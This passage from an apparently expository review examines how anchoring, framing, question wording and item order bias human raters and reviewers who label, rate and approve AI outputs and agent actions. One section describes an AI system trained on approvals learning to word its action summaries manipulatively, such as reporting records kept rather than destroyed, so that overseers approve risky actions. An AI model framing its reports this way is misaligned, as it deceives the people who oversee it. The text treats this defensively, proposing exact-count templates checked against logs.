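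In a study closer to AI oversight, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The researchers then modelled each final answer as a weighted combination of the person's first estimate, with a weight of 0.55, and the AI's, with a weight of 0.44. More experienced staff relied on the AI less, but the difference was modest.

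No group repeated the task without the AI, so the 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. A careful second look and a decent AI estimate both depend on what is in the image, so they would agree to some extent even if the person never saw the AI's number. It was also partly sensible to give weight to the AI, because the average error without time pressure fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But a tool that reduces the average error can still do net harm at the threshold where someone has to make a decision, as the AI did here at 25%. Rosbach and colleagues used that threshold because one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. Staff switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches turned a right answer into a wrong one.

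Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, the weight pathologists gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The number of harmful switches stayed the same, but the average error of the final answers in those cases rose from 19 points to 28. A pathologist who is short of time has good reason to lean on a tool that is often right, which makes this situation different from ordinary anchoring, where time was found to have no effect.

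### Choosing raters who resist anchors

If some people are hard to anchor, a developer could test applicants and hire those people. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, examined whether such a test is possible using data from 41 studies in which 9,825 people each answered several anchoring questions. If susceptibility were a stable trait, people whose answers shifted a lot toward the anchor on one question would also show large shifts on the others, but the average correlation between questions was only about 0.13.

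These studies typically used six questions. A six-question test with that correlation has a reliability of about 0.46, where 1 means perfectly consistent scores. Testers usually want at least 0.8 before they make decisions about individuals, which would take about 28 questions. Even a longer test might measure the wrong thing, because in most of the studies with consistent scores, the scores were also related to a general tendency to give large estimates, which is a different trait from being easy to anchor.

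An effect can be very large and still fail to distinguish between people if it moves nearly everyone, as a shared bias does.

People do differ consistently in a related trait, which is how far they move towards advice when revising an estimate they have already made. Röseler, Weber and colleagues exclude this trait from their measure of anchoring because the person's own first estimate may also act as an anchor. It might still be useful for selecting raters, but a test would have to include both good and bad advice, since moving towards good advice is not a fault.

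### Suggested labels and scores

The clearest evidence from AI work comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025). The researchers hired 410 online workers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people labelled each excerpt, and the researchers kept any label that at least three chose. Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels, either as a line of text, with or without a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the answer form.

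Without suggestions, the workers' majority labels matched 40% of GPT-4's. With suggestions, they matched 81% to 87%. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this. Workers who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers but not faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

The suggestions changed what the data appeared to show. The unaided group applied the label for people who based their vaccine decision on data to 4 excerpts, while a group that saw suggestions applied it to 19. GPT-4 also scored better, although the model had not changed. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong labels and missed ones, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The labels require interpretation, so the unaided majority is not always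 right. Some suggestions may have improved the labels, but testing a model against labels it has influenced is still circular.

Suggestions of this kind push every rater the same way, which undermines the common practice of treating agreement between raters as a sign of good data. In this experiment, all five workers accepted 8% of the suggested labels when the form didn't highlight them and 38% when it did, so much of the agreement in the highlighted condition came from the suggestions.

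An AI judge's score can anchor people in the same way. The post *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* criticises the common practice of showing people such a score and asking them to correct it. It cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues (2024) in which people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Developers often feed the corrections back to the AI judge as examples, so the judge partly learns from its own earlier scores.

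A review form can also tilt decisions towards acceptance by making disagreement more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Half of them had to type the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. That group marked fewer figures as wrong, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference. Everyone saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how strongly the suggestions anchored people.

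A written summary can also act as an anchor. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people an AI summary of a product's reviews and a set of customer reviews, in random order, and asked for their opinion after each. The summaries had more influence when people read them first, while the customer reviews had about the same influence in either position. People rated the customer reviews as more helpful than the summaries and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. An overseer who reads an AI's summary of a log before the log itself is in a similar position, although shopping is very different from safety review.

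### Judging before seeing the suggestion

The obvious remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) describes a detailed version for accountants, who would record an estimate, the evidence behind it and their confidence while the AI's panel is hidden. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the AI or entrenches the accountant's own mistakes.

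A randomised trial with 70 doctors suggests that when the AI is good, accuracy depends little on whether doctors consult it before or after forming their own answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had some doctors consult an AI system from the start of each case and others answer alone before consulting it. The AI-first group scored 85% and the group that answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a margin of error from about 1 to 16. The doctors who answered first had averaged 75% before seeing the AI's answer, while the AI alone scored close to 90%. Because the AI was so much better than the doctors, anything that weakened its influence was likely to lower their scores.

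Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer on cases that lasted over ten minutes, a difference that could also be due to chance. The gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, after Everett and colleagues excluded doctors who had not followed the instructions. In the trial, doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that its supposedly independent analysis drew on them. Experiments reviewed in *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) indicate that language models can anchor too, so the AI should not see the person's answer either.

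People still move towards a suggestion after recording their own judgment first. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw advice and then revised their forecast. They gave the advice a weight of 0.65 when it came from a company's AI system and 0.55 when it came from a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The effect is therefore not specific to AI, although people's wider tendency to accept AI answers can add to it.

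There is also no good evidence that judging first trains people to judge better alone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which 552 adults practised checking health claims. One group saw the AI's answer first, and another had to examine the evidence and commit to a view before seeing it. About eight days later, those who returned judged new claims without AI. The evidence-first group did no better, and the estimate slightly favoured the group that had seen the AI's answer first. But the AI's answers during practice were always correct, so the study could not test whether committing first protects people from a wrong answer, which is the main reason to do it.

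The remedy reliably provides a judgment that the suggestion cannot have influenced. A pipeline that stores only the revised answer loses that judgment. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues simulated the method with existing data from ten sets of tasks, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, and compared it with showing people the AI's advice.

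Separate judgments were 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average. People who saw advice tended to keep their own first answer. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched only 34% of the time. A tie-breaker who had not seen the AI's answer sided with it in 71% of such cases. The method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

When the AI was wrong, however, separate judgments did about 12 points worse than advice. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, the two agree and nobody looks again. If they disagree, a tie-breaker decides, and tie-breakers rejected the wrong answer only 47% of the time. The method did better on average because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If the gains and losses stayed the same size, it would lose its advantage once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%. The method is weakest in the cases that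 matter most to an overseer looking for rare, serious failures, so the overseer should also send a random share of the agreed cases to a second person.

Hiding suggestions from every reviewer can also sacrifice accuracy and speed. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant for people reviewing court cases raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time per legal requirement by 26%.

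Whether reviewers see the AI's suggestion should depend on the purpose of their judgment. Labels that test a model should come from people who have not seen its answers, because even a helpful suggestion biases the measurement. The same applies to ratings meant to teach a model what people prefer. For routine checks where the AI is usually right, a developer can show the suggestion but hide it on a random sample of items. The gap between the two sets of answers measures how far the suggestions move those reviewers, and checking the sample against known answers shows whether they move them toward the correct answers.

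## Framing, question wording and answer scales

Wording can change a judgment, just as a suggested number can. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options differently. Researchers use the word "framing" loosely, for effects that differ in their causes and in how much evidence supports them. A designer therefore can't tell from the claim that framing is robust whether to rewrite the instructions, the answer scale or the approval button.

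The two Many Labs projects tested five effects of this sort, each on between 5,900 and 7,900 people.

| What differed between the two groups | Original d | Many Labs d |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes described as lives saved or as deaths | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| "Allow" or "forbid" in a question about public speeches | 0.65 | 1.96 |
| The same saving on a cheap item or an expensive one | About 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Low or high answer options for hours of television | 0.50 | 0.49 |
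| Choosing one of two parents for custody or rejecting one | 0.35 | −0.13 |

### Gains and losses

In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem, people choose between two programmes to fight an imagined outbreak that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group reads that programme A will save 200 people, while programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group reads that 400 people will die under A, while under B there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. Both versions describe the same programmes, and B saves 200 people on average, the same number as A. Yet people tend to prefer the certain option when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

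In Many Labs 1, Klein and colleagues found an effect size (d) of 0.60, about half the original 1.13. If about half of all choices are for the certain option, the groups differed by about 29 percentage points in the replication, compared with 49 in the original study. The effect was significant in the expected direction in 31 of the 36 samples, and it varied between samples no more than would be expected by chance.

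All of those samples read about the same imaginary disease. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri and colleagues, 2020) provides broader evidence. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that they tend to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. Ruggeri and colleagues gave 17 of the 20 money choices from the original 1979 article to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results replicated for 94% of the choices and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between choices on which the theory rests. About three-quarters of the effects measured in individual countries were smaller than in 1979.

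The framing effect appeared in all 19 countries. The weakest result was the switch from avoiding risk with gains to seeking it with losses, which held in 73% of the country-level tests. Many of the failures came from one pair of choices in which people had no clear preference to reverse. A designer can therefore expect describing outcomes as gains or losses to influence risky choices in many places, but not to reverse every choice.

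### "Allow" and "forbid"

In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg found that 62% of Americans said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* gives the figures as 75% and 54%, probably because it leaves out people who had no opinion.

The Many Labs 1 result points the same way in 35 of 36 samples, but its size is hard to believe. A d of 1.96 implies a gap of about 70 percentage points, compared with 16 in 1941, and Klein and colleagues do not explain the increase. The analysis may have compared how many people said "yes" to each question. If 85% of people would allow the speeches and the rest would forbid them, 85% would say yes to allowing them and 15% would say yes to forbidding them, a gap of 70 points without any wording effect. Designers should not use the 1.96 to predict how much a change of verb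 will matter.

Survey researchers have found the effect repeatedly with other questions, so its existence doesn't depend on that figure. During Dutch municipal elections, an experiment with 31,112 users of online voting guides varied the wording of 16 political statements. Answers shifted when a statement contained "not" or a word with a negative meaning, such as "forbid".

The same thing happens when people rate texts, a task closer to rating AI answers. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, asked people how readable texts were. People were more likely to disagree with a negative question than to agree with a positive one, so the negative wording produced more favourable ratings. By the same pattern, an AI answer would get better ratings if raters were asked whether it was unclear than whether it was clear.

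Other changes of wording make no difference. Many Labs 2 repeated an experiment in which people rated how similar two countries were, such as the United States and Mexico. Naming the more prominent country first rather than second had no effect on the ratings (d = 0.01), although the original study had reported an effect.

### Savings judged against a price

In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, a shopper is buying one item for $15 and another for $125. A different branch of the shop, 20 minutes away, sells one of them for $5 less. The trip, the saving and the total bill are the same whichever item is discounted, but 68% of people said they would make the trip when the discount was on the cheaper item, compared with 29% when it was on the more expensive one.

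In Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues updated the prices and replaced the goods with a vase and a wall hanging. 49% of participants would travel for the discount on the cheap item and 32% for the discount on the expensive one (d = 0.40). The gap shrank from 39 points to 17 but was still large enough to affect many decisions.

People who approve safety measures face choices with the same structure. One extra check might cut an agent's expected failures from 15 a year to 10, and another might cut them from 125 to 120. Both prevent five failures a year, but the first sounds larger because it is a reduction of a third rather than 4%. Reviewers may not behave like shoppers here, but stating the number of failures prevented next to the percentage takes almost no effort.

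### Answer scales that suggest what is normal

In the 1980s, Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how much television they watched each day. One group answered on a scale that ran from half an hour or less to more than two and a half hours. Another group's lowest option covered anything up to 2.5 hours, and its highest was for people who watched over 4.5. Fewer people in the first group reported watching more than two and a half hours. Many Labs 1 found a d of 0.49 for this effect, with no more variation between samples than chance would produce.

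Schwarz and Strack explain this as a reasonable inference from the form. People don't remember routine habits precisely, so they estimate. They assume the researchers built the scale around ordinary behaviour and place themselves on it accordingly. The effect grows when people have to estimate more and shrinks when they have reason to doubt that the scale is relevant.

Raters who judge harm often have to estimate too, for example how often a piece of medical advice would injure someone who followed it. A rate of one in a thousand looks extreme if the options on the form end there, but low if they start there. The choice of options might raise or lower every estimate without changing which answers raters consider most dangerous. That would do little damage to training that relies on differences between answers, but it matters when the developer applies a fixed limit on estimated harm, because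 an answer could pass on one form and fail on the other. Developers who combine harm ratings from several projects should check that the projects used the same options, or collect new ratings on a single scale.

### Picking the better answer or discarding the worse

Developers could ask raters to mark the better of two answers or to throw out the worse one. A 1993 experiment by Shafir suggested that this choice matters. People imagined serving on the jury in a custody case between a parent who was average in every respect and one who had stronger good and bad points. 64% chose the parent with the extremes when asked whom to award custody to, and 55% chose the same parent when asked whom to deny it to. These shares would add up to 100% if the judgments were consistent, but they added up to 119%. Shafir concluded that people look for merits when they choose and for faults when they reject.

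If this were true of raters, a brilliant answer with a serious flaw would be chosen too often when raters pick the better answer and rejected too often when they pick the worse one. But Many Labs 2 did not replicate the effect. Among its 7,901 participants, 45.5% of those asked to award custody chose the parent with extreme good and bad traits, and 47.6% of those asked to deny custody chose the same parent. The total of 93% is slightly below 100%, whereas Shafir predicted it would be above.

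This is one scenario, and *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* cites several other experiments in which people gave more weight to bad features when rejecting. The evidence is too weak to justify redesigning a rating form, but developers should still take the easy precaution of using one instruction throughout a dataset, since switching halfway could reverse close comparisons. In the replication, the parent with the extremes would have received custody from 45.5% of the people asked whom to choose and 52.4% of those asked whom to reject, so the majority verdict changed even though the effect was small.

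### Whether responding to a frame is a mistake

People who rank the two programmes differently in the two versions of the disease problem are usually said to contradict themselves. Critics reply that the versions may not mean the same thing to a reader, so a careful reader could prefer A in one and B in the other without inconsistency. In ordinary speech, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, which makes A better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average. "400 people will die" can likewise mean that at least 400 will, so that A saves at most 200 and the gamble is better. The numbers in programme B can't be read this way, since they cover either everyone or no one.

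Many Labs 1 used the traditional wording, so its result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from this ambiguity. The ambiguity cannot explain every effect called framing, because the sums of money in Ruggeri and colleagues' choices are hard to read as "at least" amounts, and the shopping problem states every price exactly.

A speaker's choice of words can also carry information. An engineer who reports that a backup kept 90% of the files probably feared worse, while one who reports that it lost 10% probably hoped for better. Listeners who react differently to the two reports are responding to real information. In an experiment, researchers assign the wording at random, so it carries no such information, but participants have no way of knowing that.

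This defence of human judgment gives little reassurance when the AI system under review writes the description, because inferring something from a speaker's wording is sensible only if the speaker chose the words to inform. Developers who train a system on approvals reward any wording that gets its actions approved, whether or not the wording is informative. The system could learn to write that a database change "will keep 97% of the records" rather than "will destroy 3% of the records". It could also describe a pause as a certain loss of a day's work and carrying on as a small risk of something worse, and in the disease problem, describing the safe option as a certain loss is what makes people gamble.

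The developer can remove much of this freedom with a summary template that requires exact counts of both outcomes for every option, including doing nothing. An entry might read "exactly 970 records kept, exactly 30 destroyed". This removes the "at least" ambiguity, and the system can no longer choose whether to report gains or losses. The system could still leave out a risk, so a reviewer or a separate program should check the counts against the logs.

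### Instructions and approval prompts

Changing the instructions can change the standard people apply. In Many Labs 2, people sorted an object, such as a drawing of a flower, into one of two groups. Every member of one group shared a single feature with the object, while the members of the other resembled it more loosely. People chose the group with the shared feature 64% of the time when asked which group the object "belongs to", and 44% of the time when asked which group it was "most similar to" (d = 0.86). The two phrases call for different judgments, so neither answer is wrong.

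Raters face the same difficulty when instructions ask them to pick the more "helpful" answer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. A rater who always reads the word the same way will answer consistently, so repeating questions will not reveal the problem. Developers need to define the word in the instructions and ask some raters to explain how they interpreted it.

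Ghafouri and colleagues provide recent evidence that wording can change a harm rating. In a small additional survey, which they say was not a controlled experiment, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores to equivalent requests after minimal wording changes. Some shifts in their main data were plain errors. In 7.9% of 392 cases where one request was clearly more harmful than another, raters scored the less harmful one more than 15 points higher. All of these tests varied the wording of the request and kept the question put to raters the same. They therefore show that raters react to surface wording, but not how much a developer would gain by rewriting the question.

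The findings on "allow" and "forbid" could be tested on approval prompts. If they carry over, reviewers will stop more actions when the prompt reads "Allow this action?" than when it reads "Block this action?". That would favour the "Allow" wording for dangerous commands, where a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal.

*Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments, with 655 people in total, on genetically modified organisms, euthanasia and barbecues in public places. People who considered whether to forbid these things judged the arguments on each side more evenly, and moved further from their initial opinion, than people who considered whether to allow them. Asking a supervisor whether to block an agent's command, rather than whether to allow it, might therefore produce fewer refusals but a fairer assessment of the evidence. However, participants had time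 to think about these public questions, while someone supervising an agent may approve a command within seconds. The work each answer requires can also matter. Beck and colleagues found that reviewers marked fewer errors when they had to type a correction.

### Running both wordings

A developer who can't tell which wording is right can still measure how much the wording changes reviewers' decisions. The developer can randomly assign reviewers to one of two wordings that should produce the same decisions, give both groups the same items, and count the refusals in each group. "No" to allowing an action and "yes" to blocking it both count as refusals, which avoids the confusion that may have inflated the Many Labs figure.

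If the share of refusals is p₁ under one wording and p₂ under the other, with n judgments in each group, the gap is p₁ − p₂ and its 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Rugg's shares of 62% and 46% differ by 16 points. The margin of error on that gap is about 14 points with 100 judgments per wording and about 6 points with 500. These margins assume that every judgment comes from a different person. If reviewers each judge many items, their judgments provide less independent information, so the true margin is wider.

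The test items should also vary. Monin and Oppenheimer warn that even four scenarios are too few to estimate how an effect varies across materials, and give 30 as an example of a large enough set. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that checking a small part of a dataset can be informative, though they say nobody yet knows how small the part can be.

Developers can treat the gap as measurement error, but adding reviewers will not shrink it, because reviewers share the bias. Averaging the two results does not solve the problem either. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* concludes from experiments that people turn similar attitudes into different answers when asked about forbidding rather than allowing, and that the two questions are equally valid. If so, there is no reason to regard the midpoint of 54% as the true level of opposition. It is more honest to report that between 46% and 62% of reviewers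 would refuse, and to send an item for closer review if its majority verdict depends on the wording.

The test is most useful when a decision depends on an absolute level, such as the share of actions that reviewers consider unsafe. It matters less for training on comparisons, because equal harshness towards every answer cancels out. A developer should still calculate the gap separately for each kind of output. If one wording makes raters harsher only towards medical answers, for example, a reward model can learn that harshness as though it were a preference.

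A small gap between two wordings doesn't prove that the judgments are right, because both wordings can share a misleading answer scale or an undefined word. Kamoen and colleagues found that people answered reliably under every wording tested, even though the ratings differed. A single important approval doesn't provide a large sample to split between wordings, but two reviewers can each answer a different wording without conferring, and the action can wait if they disagree.

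## Contrast and order effects when items are judged together

The items around an answer can change its rating even when the question and the scale stay the same. An ordinary answer may look poor after several excellent ones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect when the rating shifts away from the quality of the surrounding items, and assimilation when it shifts towards it. Contrast has several possible causes, and some of the experiments on them have replicated much better than others.

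### Judging an item on its own

In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) asked 83 students to imagine a goodbye gift from a friend. Some read about a $55 wool coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. Others read about a $45 wool scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50. The students who imagined receiving the cheaper scarf rated their friend as more generous (5.63 versus 5.00 on a scale from 0 to 6).

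In Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues adjusted the prices for inflation and repeated the study with 7,646 people. The average ratings were 5.50 for the scarf and 4.61 for the coat. The effect size (d) was 0.78, compared with 0.69 in the original. This was one of only seven effects in the project that were larger in the replication.

Hsee attributes this to people relying on whatever they find easy to evaluate. Few people know whether $55 is a lot to spend on a goodbye gift, but anyone can see that it is near the bottom of the range for coats and that $45 is near the top for scarves. People don't need to be shown the range, because when they see one item alone, they tend to think of others of the same kind and compare it with those.

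A feature that is easy to judge can outweigh a more important one. In an earlier experiment by Hsee, people set a salary for a programmer who would work in a special computer language. One candidate had written 70 programs in it and had mediocre grades, while the other had written 10 and had excellent grades. Among people who saw only one candidate, those who saw the one with better grades offered more, presumably because people couldn't tell whether 70 programs was a lot.

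*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes separate evaluation, in which people see one option alone, from joint evaluation, in which they see the options together. Switching between the two can reverse a preference. When people saw only one serving of ice cream, those shown 7 ounces in an overfilled small cup offered to pay $2.26, and those shown 8 ounces in a large cup that looked half empty offered $1.66. People who saw both servings offered $1.85 for the larger and $1.56 for the smaller.

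Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of Hsee's experiments with 403 people. In all three, people favored the cheaper or smaller option in separate evaluation, with effect sizes of 0.99 for the gifts, 0.32 for the ice cream and 0.76 in the third experiment. The reversal in joint evaluation was weaker, at 0.33 for the ice cream, compared with 0.92 originally. In the other experiment that tested it, the effect was 0.09, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The bias in separate evaluation is therefore well established, but the evidence that seeing both options corrects it is weaker.

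### Single ratings and pairwise comparisons

A rater who scores one AI answer at a time is doing separate evaluation. If the gift result carries over, a nearly perfect birthday rhyme could score higher than a useful but incomplete answer to a hard medical question, because the rater compares each answer with what they expect from that kind of answer. Similarly, someone scoring the severity of an agent's failures might give the week's worst formatting error an 8 and a small leak of customer data a 4.

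These scores do little harm if the developer only compares answers to the same prompt, but they are misleading when the developer averages them across prompts or sets one pass mark for all prompts.

Comparing two answers to one prompt avoids most of the problem, since both belong to the same category and the rater sees both. Raters also agree more when they compare answers than when they rate them singly. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) collected 47,320 pairwise judgments of short texts, written by people or GPT-4o, that used search results to answer a query. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After correcting for unreliable workers, they found agreement of 0.41 for comparisons and 0.21 for single ratings on a four-point scale. Higher agreement doesn't prove greater accuracy, though, since raters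 can share a bias.

Most users see only one answer, so a difference that stands out when two answers are side by side may not matter to them. Hsee and Zhang argued in 2004 that people who compare options overestimate how much the differences will affect them later. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, with mixed results. Developers who want to know whether users will be satisfied should therefore also show some people a single answer.

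### Earlier questions on the same form

Raters often answer several questions about one output, and an earlier question might influence the answer to a later one. Many Labs tested two such effects, and only one replicated.

In 1991 Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked 100 people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The two answers correlated at 0.67 when the relationship question came first and at 0.32 when it came second. The researchers concluded that the first question had brought the relationship to mind, so people gave it more weight when judging their whole life.

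Klein and colleagues found correlations of 0.38 and 0.44 among 7,460 people, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. The gap between the two correlations, measured by the standard statistic q, was 0.48 in the original study and −0.07 in the replication. Earlier tasks in the session might have disturbed the effect, so they also looked at the 470 people who did this task first and found that both correlations were 0.41.

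The effect that replicated involves fairness. In a study from 1950, Americans were more willing to let communist reporters into the United States if they had first answered whether communist countries should let American reporters in. Many Labs 1 asked American participants about North Korea and participants elsewhere about a suitable country. Klein and colleagues found a d of 0.30, compared with 0.16 in the original study, with little variation between sites. The effect was significant in only 36% of the individual samples, but many had only about 100 people, and a sample that small would detect a d of 0.30 about a third of the time.

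The two results suggest that an earlier question matters more when it commits people to a principle than when it brings a topic to mind. A rater who has just approved a joke about one political party may feel obliged to approve a similar joke about another. That could make the ratings more consistent, so a developer may want to put matched cases together. The two experiments give little reason to worry that a question about tone will bias the answer to a later question about overall quality.

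### The previous item in a sequence

Studies of real decisions have found order effects, but in different directions. Wang and Pananjady (2022) review much of this evidence in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*. On average, skaters who perform one place later finish about 2% higher in the ranking. Court judges and loan reviewers tend to decide the opposite way from their previous decision, perhaps because they expect a run of similar cases to end. Real runs of similar cases are unlikely to explain this pattern, because they would make neighbouring decisions alike. Studies of sports competitions have found both contrast and assimilation.

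Labeling search results is much closer to rating AI answers. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, studied more than 300,000 labels that almost 600 trained workers produced for Microsoft's search engine Bing. Workers who began a session with "bad" were 9% more likely than usual to give that label later in the session, and those who began with "perfect" were 47% more likely to use it again. The second label was the most likely to match the first, and the influence disappeared some time after the tenth label. Leniency can't explain why the influence faded, because a lenient worker would keep giving high labels all session.

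Thomas and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with conflicting results. Shokouhi and colleagues showed raters two documents for one query and found that a perfect first document made people more likely to call the second one perfect. Scholer and colleagues controlled the quality of the first 20 documents and examined the labels raters gave the next 28. Those labels were lower after a good start and higher after a poor one, with a total difference of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found clear signs of both contrast and assimilation in three sets of crowdsourced labels.

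Thomas and colleagues suggest that the findings could be reconciled if raters start from their previous judgment and adjust it for the differences they notice. The new rating would then stay too close to the old one when the differences are hard to see, and could move too far from it when they are obvious. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in length and in whether they mixed topics, so nobody has isolated the cause. Until someone does, a developer shouldn't apply a fixed correction, such as adding two points to every answer that follows an excellent one, because it would sometimes make the error worse.

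Pairwise comparisons should be less affected by these effects, because harshness cancels out when it applies equally to both answers. Gienapp and colleagues found the same level of agreement in the first seven pairs of a session as in the later ones. This makes strong fatigue or learning unlikely over 25 minutes, but it doesn't show whether one pair influences the next.

Approving an agent's actions is more prone to these effects, because a reviewer who approves or rejects a queue of commands one by one is in much the same position as a loan reviewer.

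### Standards that drift over time

Workers' standards can also change over hours and days, regardless of which items came before. On a 100-point scale, Bing's workers scored web pages almost 4 points below average during the worst hours of the night and almost 3 points above average at the best time of day. Scores also rose by about a point for each hour of a session, while workers became faster and their scores varied less. Thomas and colleagues take this as a sign that tired workers check less and assume a page is adequate. Two versions of the search engine usually differ by no more than a few points, so the time of day alone could decide which version looks better.

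A score that normally varied by about 0.1 points from day to day once fell by almost 1.5. The drop coincided with the start of a religious festival in several of the workers' countries, and other labels collected later did not show it.

An AI developer would have the same problem if it compared November ratings of a new model's answers with June ratings of the old model's answers. The raters may have become stricter since June, especially if better models have changed what they consider a good answer.

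### Position in a side-by-side comparison

Some raters favour the answer on the left. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 untrained workers two pages of search results that differed only in background, one white and the other a glaring green. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. In the Bradley-Terry model, the left-side advantage was about 0.3, well below the 0.8 in the earlier worked example. Among experienced workers, who gave more than 50,000 judgments of about 5,000 pairs, the advantage was only about 2%.

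Gienapp and colleagues found no position effect in their comparisons. They reasoned that if raters favoured one side, those who saw a pair in the same order would agree with each other more than with those who saw it reversed. The raters showed no such difference. But agreement was already low, and a 2% preference would hardly have changed it. The result makes a large position effect unlikely but doesn't rule out the small one that Thomas and colleagues measured.

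Even a small advantage from this bias can matter when a developer compares two nearly equal versions of a model. The bias is also one of the easiest to fix.

### Adding a third answer

Adding a third option can change how people choose between two others. Suppose raters are divided between answer A, which is thorough but long, and answer B, which is brief. The developer adds an answer that is as long as A but less thorough, which makes it plainly worse than A but not plainly worse than B. If more raters now prefer A to B, the extra answer has acted as a decoy.

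Huber, Payne and Puto reported this decoy effect in 1982. The workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues lists irrelevant alternatives first among the distortions in human feedback, but the evidence for the effect is weaker than its place on that list suggests. Neither Many Labs project tested it. In 2014, two teams of marketing researchers (Frederick, Lee and Baskin; Yang and Lynn) reported that the effect appeared when a few numbers described each option but mostly did not when people saw pictures or ordinary descriptions. Huber and his co-authors replied that the effect depends on people noticing that the decoy is worse, and that strong existing preferences can prevent it.

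In a 2018 study, Eickhoff produced a decoy effect among people who judged search results. Thomas and colleagues point out that Eickhoff designed the interface and chose the documents to bring the bias out, so the study shows an extreme case. In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues list the decoy effect as something to check for in paid labelling work, but its inclusion isn't evidence that the bias is common there.

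Long AI answers are more like the realistic options that produced weak results than like a table of prices and quality scores, because raters can seldom tell at a glance that one long answer is worse than another in every respect. The risk is higher when a batch contains several near-copies from the same model, because a flaw in one copy is easy to spot. A developer who asks people to rank four or more answers at once can test for the effect by showing some raters only two of the answers and checking whether the preference between those two changes.

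### Randomising, reference examples and repeated items

The usual precautions do different things, and some only spread a bias out.

| Measure | Effect on the bias |
|---|---|
| Show each pair equally often in both orders | Cancels the average advantage of one side |
| Give each rater a separate random order | Turns the influence of earlier items into noise |
| Mix old and new models' answers in one batch | Removes drift from the comparison, but not from the scores |
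| Give all raters the same reference examples | Steadies the standard, but a poor choice of examples biases everyone |
| Repeat some items later | Measures drift without removing it |

Suppose a strong answer lowers the rating of the next one by 4 points and a weak answer raises it by 4. If all raters see the same order, an answer that follows a strong one loses 4 points however many people rate it. If each rater sees a different random order, the shifts partly cancel, and the typical error in an average of 16 ratings is 1 point. With only one rating per item, there is nothing to average, so the error remains as noise.

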